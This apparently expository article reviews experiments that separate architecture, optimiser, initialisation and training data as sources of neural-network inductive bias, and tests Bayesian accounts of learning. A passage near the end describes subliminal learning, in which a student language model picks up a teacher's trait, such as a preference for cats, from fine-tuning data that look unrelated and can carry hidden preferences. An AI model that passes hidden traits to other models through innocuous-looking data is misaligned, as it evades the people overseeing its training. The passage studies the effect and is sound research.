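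### Architecture or optimiser?

If the training set is tiny, researchers can sample from the posterior without a Gaussian process. They generate random networks and keep only those that fit every example, a method known as guess and check. Chiang and colleagues used it in 2023 to argue that the architecture explains most of a network's generalisation and that the optimiser has only a secondary effect.

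Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of that result to the initial weights. Using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they collected 2,000 random networks and 2,000 trained networks that fitted every image. With the 2023 study's initial weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the random networks averaged 82.8% test accuracy and the trained ones 83.6%. With a standard, smaller scale of initial weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the random networks' accuracy hardly changed.

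Rescaling a layer in these ReLU networks changes the size of the outputs but not the class the network chooses, so it has no effect on guess and check. It does affect training, because large weights produce large outputs, which make the objective very small as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. The gradients are then tiny, and training almost stops. In the comparison with larger weights, the optimiser had therefore barely improved on its first perfect fit.

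Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the networks. They attribute the effect to the architecture if random and trained networks respond in the same way, and to the optimiser if only the trained networks respond.

| Change | Random networks that fit | Trained networks | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | Accuracy about the same | Accuracy improves | Optimiser |
| More layers | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls or stays the same | Architecture |

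The pattern held for three kinds of network, apart from a slight improvement in one set of random networks as they became wider. Widening the layers also didn't change the chance of fitting the training set. Trained networks, however, had larger margins, meaning that the training images lay further from the boundary between the two classes. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random networks that already fitted all the training images, SGD almost always improved the networks' test accuracy.

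Peleg and Hein point out that these results don't show that depth is generally harmful. Their training sets had at most 32 images in the main comparisons, because the computation needed for guess and check grows exponentially with the number of examples. Deeper networks may do better with more data. The attribution to the optimiser also holds only for a given architecture, since SGD improved the wide networks more than the narrow ones.

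Whether the prior or the optimiser contributes more depends on how the reduction in error is measured, which helps explain why researchers disagree about which source is primary. An unbiased learner would get 50% of the test images wrong. Random networks that fit the 16 examples get about 17.2% wrong, and trained networks with the standard initial weights get 3.7% wrong. The prior removes 32.8 percentage points of error and the optimiser another 13.5, so the prior contributes more by that measure. But the optimiser contributes more proportionally, since the prior divides the number of errors by 2.9 and the optimiser then divides it by 4.6.

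Peleg and Hein also object that the Gaussian-process estimate assumes infinitely wide layers and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues reply in their 2025 paper that the estimate closely matched their small trained network, and that width matters mainly for improving a network that already generalises. Peleg and Hein's random networks behaved similarly at every width, which suggests that width may not affect the prior much. But their trained networks changed with width, so a good approximation to the prior can still predict the result of training poorly.

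### How training can change the starting point

The Bayesian Gaussian process also lacks feature learning, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the 2025 paper. An ordinary network learns features, such as detectors for edges or shapes, by adjusting its inner layers to the data during training. The 2025 version adds that SGD probably makes feature learning possible, and that this likely helps explain why deep networks do better than other methods on large data sets. The close match on 100 test images may therefore not carry over to tasks where learned features matter more. According to the 2020 paper, other researchers who simulated Bayesian networks of finite width also found larger differences from SGD.

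The initial weights can affect a trained network for a long time or hardly at all. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 different scales of initial weights. They measured the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

| Training, with batches of 128 images | Gap in test accuracy |
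|---|---|
| SGD with small steps | 26.5 points |
| AdamW | 4.7 points |
| Adam | 4.3 points |
| Muon, a newer optimiser | 4.0 points |
| SGD with small steps and 5,000 passes, at five of the 25 scales | Almost unchanged |
| Well-tuned SGD | 0.0 points |

With small steps, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, so the difference was not visible in training accuracy. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data didn't remove it. The well-tuned version used larger steps, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images, and reached 94.2% test accuracy. Das and colleagues conclude that some measures that improve generalisation also erase the effect of the initial scale.

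The experiment doesn't show that good training erases the prior over functions. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals and so largely cancels a change in the size of the weights before it. The scale of the initial weights therefore probably had little effect on which functions the untrained networks computed, and more effect on how far each training step moved them. A bias towards simple functions that comes from the architecture could persist after the effect of the scale has gone. Anyone attributing a behaviour to initial weights should repeat the comparison with the optimiser and settings that the real model used.

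### Noisy data and larger models

A preference for simple functions can also make a network miss the right one. Parity is a useful test of this because it is easy to state but hard to learn. The answer is 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and the learner has to discover which bits count. A learner that misses even one of them does no better than chance. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers and plain multilayer networks on parity tasks, some of which included wrong labels. The transformers handled wrong labels better than the multilayer networks but did poorly when the parity involved many bits. The multilayer networks learned complex parities better as the amount of data grew.

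Paren attributes the contrast to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and a lower learning rate. It also used weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), which the multilayer network did not. With a fixed number of training steps, more examples sometimes made the transformer less accurate even on its own training set, which reflects a difference in the speed of learning rather than a preference among rules.

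Simplicity bias isn't a fixed property of neural networks. Paren cites work in which Teney and colleagues linked it to components such as activation functions and layer normalisation, then designed activation functions that favoured complex functions.

None of these experiments measured a prior over functions in a large language model, and the methods would be very hard to extend that far. In the 2020 study, a million sampled networks were enough for 100 test images, but Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the test set roughly squares the number required, which would mean about a trillion networks for 200 images. Pretraining even 10,000 large language models from different random weights would be far too expensive. Their outputs are also probabilities over many possible next chunks of text, rather than a short list of yes-or-no answers.

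Starting from a pretrained model doesn't solve the problem. Its weights are one fixed setting, so the formula for P(f) would give a probability of 1 to the function the model already computes. A researcher would have to define the prior another way, for instance from the model's answers to prompts.

Studies cited by Das and colleagues offer some indirect evidence at this scale. They found that random seeds and initial weights affected the pretraining and fine-tuning of language models. This shows that the starting point matters, but not that it favours simple functions. In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity. They consider this likely but don't test it.

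## Varying the learner and the training data separately

A researcher can also separate the learner's effects from the data's by experiment, without describing the network in Bayesian terms. In what statisticians call a crossed design, the researcher trains several learners on several data sets, in every combination, and compares the resulting models.

### Two learners and two data sets

Suppose learner 1 follows a rule in 90% of test cases after training on data set A, and in 30% after training on data set B. The figures for learner 2 are 40% and 20%.

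| | Data set A | Data set B | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Learner 2 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Effect of the learner | 50 points | 10 points | |

On average, switching learners changes the result by 30 points, and switching datasets changes it by 40 points. But switching learners changes the result by 50 points on dataset A and by only 10 on dataset B. This 40-point gap is the interaction between the learner and the data.

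Because of the interaction, no single percentage of the behaviour is "due to the data". Changing both the learner and the data raises the figure from 20%, the lowest in the table, to 90%, the highest. Changing the data first adds 20 points and changing the learner then adds 50, so the data account for 29% of the rise. In the reverse order, the learner adds 10 points and the data add 60, so the data account for 86%.

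Statisticians often divide up the variance instead, which avoids the question of order. In this example the data account for 55% of the variance, the learner for 31% and the interaction for 14%. But these shares depend on which data sets the researcher includes. If the researcher replaces B with a data set C on which learner 1 follows the rule in 80% of cases and learner 2 in 30%, the data's share falls to about 4%, even though the learners and data set A are the same as before.

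Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale. If a change of learner raises a figure from 50% to 90% on one data set and from 90% to about 99% on another, the effects are 40 and 9 percentage points. But the odds rise ninefold in both cases, so there is no interaction in log odds. The interaction in the table does appear in log odds, since switching from learner 2 to learner 1 multiplies the odds by 13.5 on A and by only 1.7 on B.

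It is hard to change one property of a learner while holding everything else fixed. Some researchers multiply a network's output by a constant, the readout scale, to control how much its internal features change during training. This also changes the size of the training steps, so they divide the learning rate by the square of the constant. Singh and colleagues showed that this correction suits plain gradient descent with a squared-error objective, but not the optimiser and objective they used to train their transformers. A larger readout scale delayed generalisation when they applied the correction, but a smaller one delayed it when they kept the learning rate fixed.

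### Training data that fit two rules

The effect of the learner is easiest to see when the training set is ambiguous. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn statements into questions, using data that fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule. In each network, an encoder read the statement word by word and a decoder wrote the question. McCoy and colleagues trained every design from 100 random starts, then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules disagree. They recorded how often the question began with the main verb's auxiliary, as the hierarchical rule requires.

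The experiments began with two parts of the architecture that have no obvious connection to grammar. The recurrent unit updates the network's memory after each word, and attention lets the decoder use the encoder's earlier states. Location-based attention decides how much weight to give each state without using its contents, while content-based attention takes the contents into account.

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
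|---|---|---|---|
| SRN (the simplest) | failed the training task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Switching from location-based to content-based attention raised the SRN's figure by 21 points and lowered the GRU's by 61. Averaging the two effects gives a drop of 20 points, which is far from the change in either network. The figures are medians, and individual runs varied widely. SRNs with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90% depending only on the random seed, so a single run of each design could easily have reversed the comparison.

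GRUs and LSTMs do about equally well in most applications, so the difference between them here is surprising. McCoy and colleagues traced part of it to a small difference in how the networks limit their internal values. A GRU keeps these values between −1 and 1, whereas part of an LSTM's memory has no limit, which makes it easier to count words and so track their order. With location-based attention, adding a limit to the LSTM raised its figure from 5% to 43%, and removing the GRU's limit lowered its figure from 78% to 54%.

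The GRU with location-based attention looked hierarchical on questions, but a second task showed that it has no general bias towards hierarchical rules. The networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present, where the verb in "my zebra by the yaks swam" should become "swims" (agreeing with the zebra) and not "swim" (agreeing with the nearest noun). The same GRU followed the hierarchical rule 0% of the time, and every other network that processed words in sequence did so less than 6% of the time. Whatever made some of them look hierarchical on questions was specific to that task.

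Only one design followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. Its encoder and decoder were built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence. To find out whether the network's shape or the information in the trees was responsible, McCoy and colleagues varied the two separately. They gave a sequential network the correct trees as brackets in its text, and they gave a tree-shaped network trees that always branched to the right, regardless of the sentence's grammar.

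| Questions | Without correct trees | With correct trees |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential network | 1% | 35% |
| Tree-shaped network | 5% | 99% |

Correct trees alone added 34 points, and the tree shape alone added 4. Together they added 98, which is 60 more than the sum of their separate effects. Most of the hierarchical preference therefore came from the combination and can't be credited to either one alone. An architecture's stated purpose is also an unreliable guide to its preference. Another architecture, the ON-LSTM, has a memory meant to encourage tree-like processing, but it followed the hierarchical rule on only 5% of questions.

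In the last comparison, McCoy and colleagues changed the data by training the sequential GRU and the tree-shaped network on sets that included examples for which the rules give different outputs.

| Training data | Sequential network follows the hierarchical rule | Tree-shaped network follows it | Effect of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit both rules | 1% | 99% | 98 points |
| Fit only the hierarchical rule | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
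| Fit only the linear rule | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Both networks could learn either rule, and their architecture affected which one they learned only when the data fit both. An experiment using only unambiguous data would have shown no difference between them.

### How the rest of the training set can decide the rule

The training examples for a task can fit more than one rule while other examples in the training set favour one of them. In the question experiments, the networks also had to copy some statements unchanged, and these could include sentence types that the researchers had withheld from the questions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) showed in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that the copied statements largely determine which rule a transformer learns.

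The position of the relative clause in the training sentences affected which rule the networks learned. In "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", the clause separates the subject from its verb, which linguists call centre embedding. In "the newts do see my yak who does fly", the clause comes at the end, which makes the sentence right-branching. Qin and colleagues kept all the question examples, changed only the statements to be copied, and trained 50 networks on each version. Every network handled new sentences of the trained kinds perfectly. But none of the networks trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule, while those whose copied statements were all centre-embedded strongly favoured it.

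Qin and colleagues attribute this to the information a network needs to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the verb directly follows its subject, so the previous word is enough to predict it. Centre embedding can put any number of words between the subject and the verb, so a network predicts the verb better if it tracks the sentence's structure.

Ahuja and colleagues had earlier found that transformers did better on such questions when the objective covered every word. Qin and colleagues trained their networks with that objective too, but it didn't help when the data had no centre-embedded statements. So the effect of the objective probably depends on the data. Confirming this would also require training networks with the narrower objective on data without centre-embedded statements.

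The mix of sentences also affected whether a network settled on a rule. Qin and colleagues measured instability on test sentences where the rules disagree, as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 training steps apart. Runs that became stable ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy, so each consistently followed one rule. When the copied statements mixed the two sentence types, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule, some on the linear rule, and others kept fluctuating between the two.

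Averaging over training runs can hide whether the data affect how many networks adopt the rule or how often each network applies it. If three networks always apply the rule and one never does, the average is 75%, the same as if all four apply it 75% of the time. Crossed designs with neural networks should therefore report individual runs as well as averages.

The variety of sentence structures in the training data also affected what the networks learned, separately from sentence type. Qin and colleagues counted how many different grammatical structures the copied centre-embedded statements contained. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had already seen. With five to twenty, training was unstable. With fifty or more, the networks reliably adopted the rule. The pattern was the same when the data favoured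 the linear rule. The networks were small transformers with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to larger models.

### Shape and texture in image networks

Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify images by texture. The networks usually labelled a knife with an elephant's skin "elephant", while people labelled it "knife". In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) investigated whether this tendency came from the networks or from the photographs.

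Researchers first took images whose shape and texture conflicted, and trained some networks to identify the shape and others the texture. In the clearest test, the images were large letters made of small copies of another letter, and the networks learned to identify shape at least as accurately as texture. So the networks were able to use shape, even though they tended to rely on texture after training on ImageNet.

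Hermann and colleagues then crossed training objectives with architectures. They measured shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Objective | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the photograph's label | 29.8% | 21.9% |
| Predict how far the photograph was rotated | 47.0% | 32.3% |
| Match altered copies of the same photograph | 29.9% | 14.4% |

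AlexNet, the older architecture, had more shape bias than ResNet-50 under all three objectives, and both networks had the most shape bias when trained to predict rotation. Hermann and colleagues describe the effects of architecture and objective as largely independent. That makes the averages more useful here than in the grammar experiments, although switching to rotation added 17 points in AlexNet and only 10 in ResNet-50.

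Altering the training photographs had a larger effect. Distorting the colours, adding blur and noise, and cropping less severely raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 55.2%. Training for three times as long raised it to 62.2%, though this last step did not change the data. As shape bias rose, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, an objective that needs no labels, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for the network trained on labels. But the training data also differed, because SimCLR alters the photographs in its own way. When Hermann and colleagues altered them in the same way for the network trained on labels, its shape bias rose to 40.4%, so the objective had not caused the difference.

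Hermann and colleagues conclude that the data matter most, but this depends on counting alterations to the photographs, such as cropping and blurring, as part of the data. The original photographs never changed, so someone who counts only those as data would treat the alterations as part of the learner and draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

### Architecture against initial weights

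A crossed design can also compare two parts of the learner. Bencomo and colleagues combined four architectures with either random or meta-learned initial weights. Meta-learning trains a network on many tasks to find initial weights from which it can quickly learn new tasks of the same kind. They meta-trained 430 models.

In one task, the network received pictures of objects that varied in colour, shape, size and pattern, and had to learn a true-or-false concept such as "red and not striped". The table gives the accuracy after ten examples.

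| Architecture | Random weights, 200 training steps | Meta-learned weights, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer network | 0.775 | 0.935 |
| Convolutional network | 0.842 | 0.937 |
| LSTM | 0.818 | 0.946 |
| Transformer | 0.807 | 0.943 |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.067 | 0.011 |

Meta-learning almost removed the differences in accuracy between architectures. Part of this narrowing occurred because the accuracies were closer to 1 and had less room to differ. The gap also shrank when measured in odds, but by less. The best architecture's odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times the worst one's with random initial weights and 1.22 times with meta-learned ones. The meta-learning method also tuned the size and direction of the training step for each weight, so the initial weights may not account for the whole effect.

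Meta-learning doesn't always close the gap between architectures. On the handwritten characters from the first section, it raised the transformer from 11.9% to 89.6%, close to the convolutional network's 94.9%. The LSTM reached only 26.0%, and its gap with the convolutional network grew slightly. Architecture also mattered more when the meta-training tasks were less suitable. After meta-training on ancient alphabets only, the convolutional network still reached 89.8%, but the transformer dropped to 55.4%.

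All the architectures failed on tasks far from their meta-training. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained the networks to infer a remainder function, such as the remainder after dividing by 7, from noisy examples, using divisors from 1 to 20. The mean squared error was below 0.3 on those divisors, but above 50 for every architecture on divisors from 21 to 40.

In some cases the meta-learned weights were worse than random ones. An LSTM given examples covering every number from 0 to 99 had an error of 113 on the larger divisors, compared with 38 after one step from random weights. Plots of another LSTM's answers suggest that this happened because meta-learning had created a strong bias that was wrong for the new task. That LSTM kept fitting curves like those of the smaller divisors, even though the examples clearly didn't match them.

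### Putting a chosen prior into a network

Meta-learning also lets a researcher decide in advance what bias a network should have. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) starts from a Bayesian model with an explicit prior that favours artificial languages with short descriptions. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB" (AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on).

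They transferred this prior to an LSTM by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a language from the prior, and draw separate training and test strings from the language.
2. Copy the network, and train the copy on the training strings.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the original network's initial weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.

Languages with a high prior probability appear more often, so the initial weights become best suited to learning them. The network receives the prior only through the sampled strings.

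McCoy and Griffiths tested the meta-trained LSTM on 56 languages that they had kept out of the meta-training. It learned from about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while a network with the same architecture and training procedure but ordinary initial weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained LSTM took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, and the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days. The LSTM was therefore fast enough to train on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, which was too much for the Bayesian model. It learned some aspects of English syntax better than a standard network did.

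Here the researchers chose the bias and observed its effect with the architecture held fixed, whereas in most experiments they would have to infer the bias from behaviour. Still, fast learning is only indirect evidence that the network has the intended prior. A more direct test would give the network strings that fit two languages equally well and check whether it chooses between them in proportion to their prior probabilities. The transfer also worked less well in transformers than in LSTMs.

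### When the same data affect some learners and not others

In subliminal learning, a language model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A teacher model, instructed to be obsessed with cats, continues lists of numbers. After fine-tuning on those numbers, a student model sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

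Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that the teacher and the student share their initial weights. A simplified case shows why sharing them could matter. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's be θ + δ, where δ is a small change that produced the trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs under a squared-error objective, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

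δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

So unless the student's and teacher's outputs already agree, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction whatever the inputs are about, which is why the trait can spread through lists of numbers. If the student starts from unrelated weights, δ is no longer small and the guarantee no longer holds. The derivation is only a rough model of the cat experiment, where an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour and the student trained on text sampled from the teacher.

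Researchers disagree about how much the learner matters in subliminal learning. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as largely independent of the model's architecture and optimisation. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. A crossed design could help settle this. Researchers could give the same lists of numbers to students that do and don't share the teacher's initial weights, then fine-tune half of each group with LoRA and the other half by updating all the weights.

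### Comparing learners by the examples they rely on

Two learners can give the same answers for different reasons, and comparing their scores won't reveal this. The ModelDiff method compares which training examples each learner relies on. For each learner, the researcher trains many models on random subsets of the same training set and records their answers to each test example. A regression then gives every training example a weight, which estimates how much including it raises or lowers the score for the correct answer.

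Suppose two networks both recognise a photograph of a cow in a field. If one network's largest weights fall on photographs of cows and the other's fall on photographs of grass, the second network may be relying on the background. The weights alone don't confirm this, but a researcher can test it by pasting the cow onto a beach and checking whether only the second network's answer changes.

The method takes a lot of compute because each learner needs many training runs. The regression also assumes that each training example contributes separately, so it can miss examples that matter only in combination.

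### When retraining is too expensive

A researcher with one trained model might save money by changing only the learner, then only the data, and never both, but this misses any interaction between the two. In the opening example, starting from learner 1 on data set A, changing the learner lowers the rate of rule-following by 50 points, and changing the data lowers it by 60. Adding these effects predicts that learner 2 on data set B will follow the rule in 90 − 50 − 60 = −20% of cases. The true figure is 20%, and the 40-point error is the interaction. If the budget allows only one extra run, it should be the combination in which both change.

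Fine-tuning a pretrained model on different data sets takes far less compute than pretraining again. This method measures the effect of the fine-tuning data from one starting point, and it can reveal a preference that the model already had, but not where that preference came from. Researchers need models with different pretraining to tell whether the hierarchical preference in the pretrained networks that Mueller and Linzen review came from the pretraining text or the architecture.

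Small models make full crossed designs practical. Teney and colleagues trained more than 6,000 small models to test which activation functions suit which data. They also ran controls that would be impractical at full scale, such as fitting activation functions to text with its tokens in scrambled order. These functions worked very poorly, so the benefit of functions fitted to ordinary text didn't come merely from word frequencies. They found that fitted functions improved accuracy by 1.3% in a model that learned all 56 types of mathematics question, but by 3.5% to 7.5% in models that learned a single type. The gain on mathematics persisted with more data and more layers.

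Experiments on small models can show that a certain change in the data is enough to change the rule a network learns, and they can refute a claim that all networks behave in some way. They can't reliably predict the size or even the direction of an effect in a large model. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted both a counting rule (as many opening as closing brackets) and a nesting rule (every closing bracket has an earlier partner). The string ")(" distinguishes the two because it satisfies the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

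Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers, but it made the nesting rule more common in networks with two. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Extrapolating from one-layer to two-layer networks would therefore have given the wrong direction for the effect of weight decay. It is safer to run small models at several sizes and check that the effect keeps its direction as size grows.

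Li and colleagues also tried to identify a network's rule without testing it on strings for which the two possible rules give different answers. They looked for attention heads (the components that determine which symbols a network draws on) that singled out the points where nesting breaks down. Networks whose heads did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. But switching the heads off showed that some of them worked against the nesting rule, so the heads helped predict which rule a network followed but didn't always cause it to follow that rule. Li and colleagues needed many networks whose rules they had already tested to learn what the heads indicated, and a researcher with a single large model doesn't have those.

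Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the effect of fine-tuning data without training. They ran the data through the original model, averaged its internal signals, and added that average to the model's signals while it answered test questions. This took between a tenth and just over a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each of four favourites. In each case, the fine-tuning data seemed unrelated to all four but carried a hidden preference for that favourite.

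| Favourite | Original model | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions were close for the panda and the UK. It predicted much too small an increase for Reagan and a change in the wrong direction for New York City. Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the fine-tuned model, choosing the strength requires training that model first.

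In the control for the New York City result, fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden preference lowered the figure even further, to 0.8%. So the drop of about 72 points came mostly from fine-tuning itself, and the hidden preference raised the figure by 2.6 points relative to the control.

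## Testing whether a network learns as Bayes' rule says

A crossed design measures how much changing the learner or the data affects what is learned, and it works for any kind of learner. Calling the learner's part a prior and the data's a likelihood is a stronger claim, because it implies that one fixed prior, combined with each new data set by Bayes' rule, will predict what the network learns. Researchers have tested this claim by fitting Bayesian models to trained networks and by looking for behaviour that no Bayesian learner would show.

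### Matching grammars to transformers

Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars using sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims". Both nouns are singular, so the sentence fits both the hierarchical rule (the verb agrees with the subject) and the linear rule (the verb agrees with the nearest noun).

The researchers wrote by hand a grammar for each rule and trained transformers only on sentence types that both grammars can produce. A sentence type is a sequence of categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. They also considered two extreme grammars, a flat grammar that lists the sentence types in the training data and a one-state grammar that lets any category follow any other.

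The prior favours small grammars. Each extra symbol for a kind of phrase halves a grammar's prior probability, and extra rules lower it further. The likelihood is the probability that the grammar would generate the training sentence types. Ahuja and colleagues didn't fit any part of this calculation to the transformers' behaviour.

| Grammar | 120 types: log prior | Log likelihood | Sum | 12 types: log prior | Log likelihood | Sum |
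|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar's log prior is 252 units higher than the linear grammar's. Its log likelihood is 23 units lower, so its log posterior is 229 units higher. Consistent with this comparison, the transformer trained on these types produced the verb predicted by the hierarchical rule nearly 100% of the time on new sentences where the two rules differ.

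The result for 12 types is harder to interpret. The hierarchical grammar still scores 17 log units higher than the linear one, but the transformer chose the hierarchical verb only about half the time. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the one-state grammar has the highest posterior, so a Bayesian learner wouldn't adopt either rule. However, a researcher who compared only those two rules would have predicted the wrong outcome. The explanation could be tested further by checking whether the network ignores agreement even in sentences of the trained kinds, as it would if it had adopted the one-state grammar.

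Ahuja and colleagues tried 49 combinations of settings for the prior, and none changed which grammar won on either data set. The choice of what to count as one piece of data mattered more. To model sentence structure separately from word frequencies, they counted each sentence type once, although the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences. If the 120 types were equally common, each would occur about 417 times. Counting every sentence would then increase the linear grammar's advantage in fitting the data from 23 units to about 9,600, far more than the prior could offset, and the flat grammar would beat both. The Bayesian model therefore matches the transformer only if the learner heavily discounts repeated sentence types, much as the discounting coin learner does with flips.

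### Predicting when a network memorises

Two data sets can't test a Bayesian model thoroughly. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used hundreds of training runs. In one of its three tasks, a small transformer had to predict the next ball in a sequence. Each training sequence was drawn from a single urn, and the number of urns ranged from 4 to 4,096.

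A network can do this task in two ways. It can memorise the training urns and work out which one the balls probably came from, or it can use a general strategy of counting each colour and adding one to each count. Suppose there were two training urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 80%, and a new sequence has six reds in ten draws. Under the memorising strategy, the odds are 16 to 1 that the balls came from the second urn, and the next ball has a 76% chance of being red. The general strategy gives (6 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) ≈ 58%.

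Each strategy is a Bayesian predictor with its own prior over urns. Wurgaft and colleagues then treated training itself as Bayesian inference about which strategy to use:

log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the general and memorising strategies on the training data, so the first term measures how much better memorising fits. K_G and K_M are the strategies' estimated complexities, measured as the compressed size of the code and data needed to carry them out. The first term is the log likelihood ratio, and the second is the log prior odds.

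Early in training, the prior dominates and the model predicts the simpler strategy, which is usually the general one. Evidence for memorising then builds up, because memorising fits the training urns better. More urns make the memorised list longer, so the switch to memorising takes more training. If α were 0.5, four times as many steps would only double the evidence.

The researchers fitted the model's three parameters, α, β and γ, to the network's predictions under some training conditions and tested the model on others. They repeated this for 72 combinations of task and network settings, each with 11 training runs. The table shows how closely the model's predictions matched the networks' on average.

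| Task | Measure | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next ball | Rank correlation | 0.97 |
| Fitting a noisy linear relationship | Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.97 |
| Labelling items | Agreement | 0.92 |

Three parameters per combination is very few for results this close. The model also predicted that the time before memorising takes over would grow faster than linearly with the number of urns, and it did, though the last two measured times departed from the predicted curve.

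The researchers had to make some adjustments to get this match. They excluded the earliest part of training, where the Bayesian model doesn't apply. In three conditions of the labelling task, the model failed to predict that networks would memorise a few items, which the researchers corrected by multiplying the code size of the general strategy by five. Networks trained with a constant step size also stopped short of full memorisation, although the Bayesian model predicts that they should eventually reach it. Shrinking the steps over time sometimes removed this difference, but small changes to the training schedule could bring it back.

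The fitted prior changed with the learner. Wider networks had a smaller β, which means a weaker complexity penalty in the fitted model. But the time at which a network switches strategies isn't enough to separate the prior from the likelihood, because doubling both γ and the complexity penalty makes the switch sharper without changing when it happens. The estimate therefore also depends on how gradual the switch is.

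### The order of the examples

A good fit doesn't show that the network combines evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of independent examples, and the product is the same in any order. Gradient training changes the weights after each batch, so the effect of a batch can depend on which batches came before it.

One simple network has a single weight, which is its estimate of a coin's chance of landing heads. The weight starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. After eight heads followed by two tails, it ends at 0.64. If the tails come first, it ends at 0.74. The Bayesian coin learner with a Beta(5, 5) prior reaches 0.65 in both cases.

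The network's answers depend on the order of the examples because its step size is constant. If the steps shrank as 1/11, 1/12, 1/13 and so on, the network would give exactly the Bayesian learner's answers in any order. The order also has no effect on gradient descent over the whole training set, which adds up the gradients of all the examples before each step.

A network may still be a sampler if the order of its training data affects which rule it learns in a single run. Training usually shuffles the data, and the shuffled order may be one of the random influences that determine which rule the network learns. A better test is to train many networks from random starts on each of several chosen orders, such as simple sentences first and complex sentences first. If the learner is a sampler, each rule should turn up as often under one order as under any other.

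A network that fails this test could still match a different kind of Bayesian model. For example, someone who thinks a coin's bias drifts over time should give recent flips more weight. Failing the test rules out only Bayesian models that treat the examples as interchangeable, including every coin and grammar model discussed so far.

### Coherence and the martingale test

For pretrained models, researchers have mostly tested in-context learning, so the results don't show whether pretraining itself was Bayesian.

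*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for reading a language model's outputs as posterior probabilities. It tests coherence by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, if a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and gives the event not happening 0.5, anyone who accepts these as fair prices will pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns $1. The paper elicits related probabilities first in separate chats and then in a single chat, since a model might be consistent only within one conversation.

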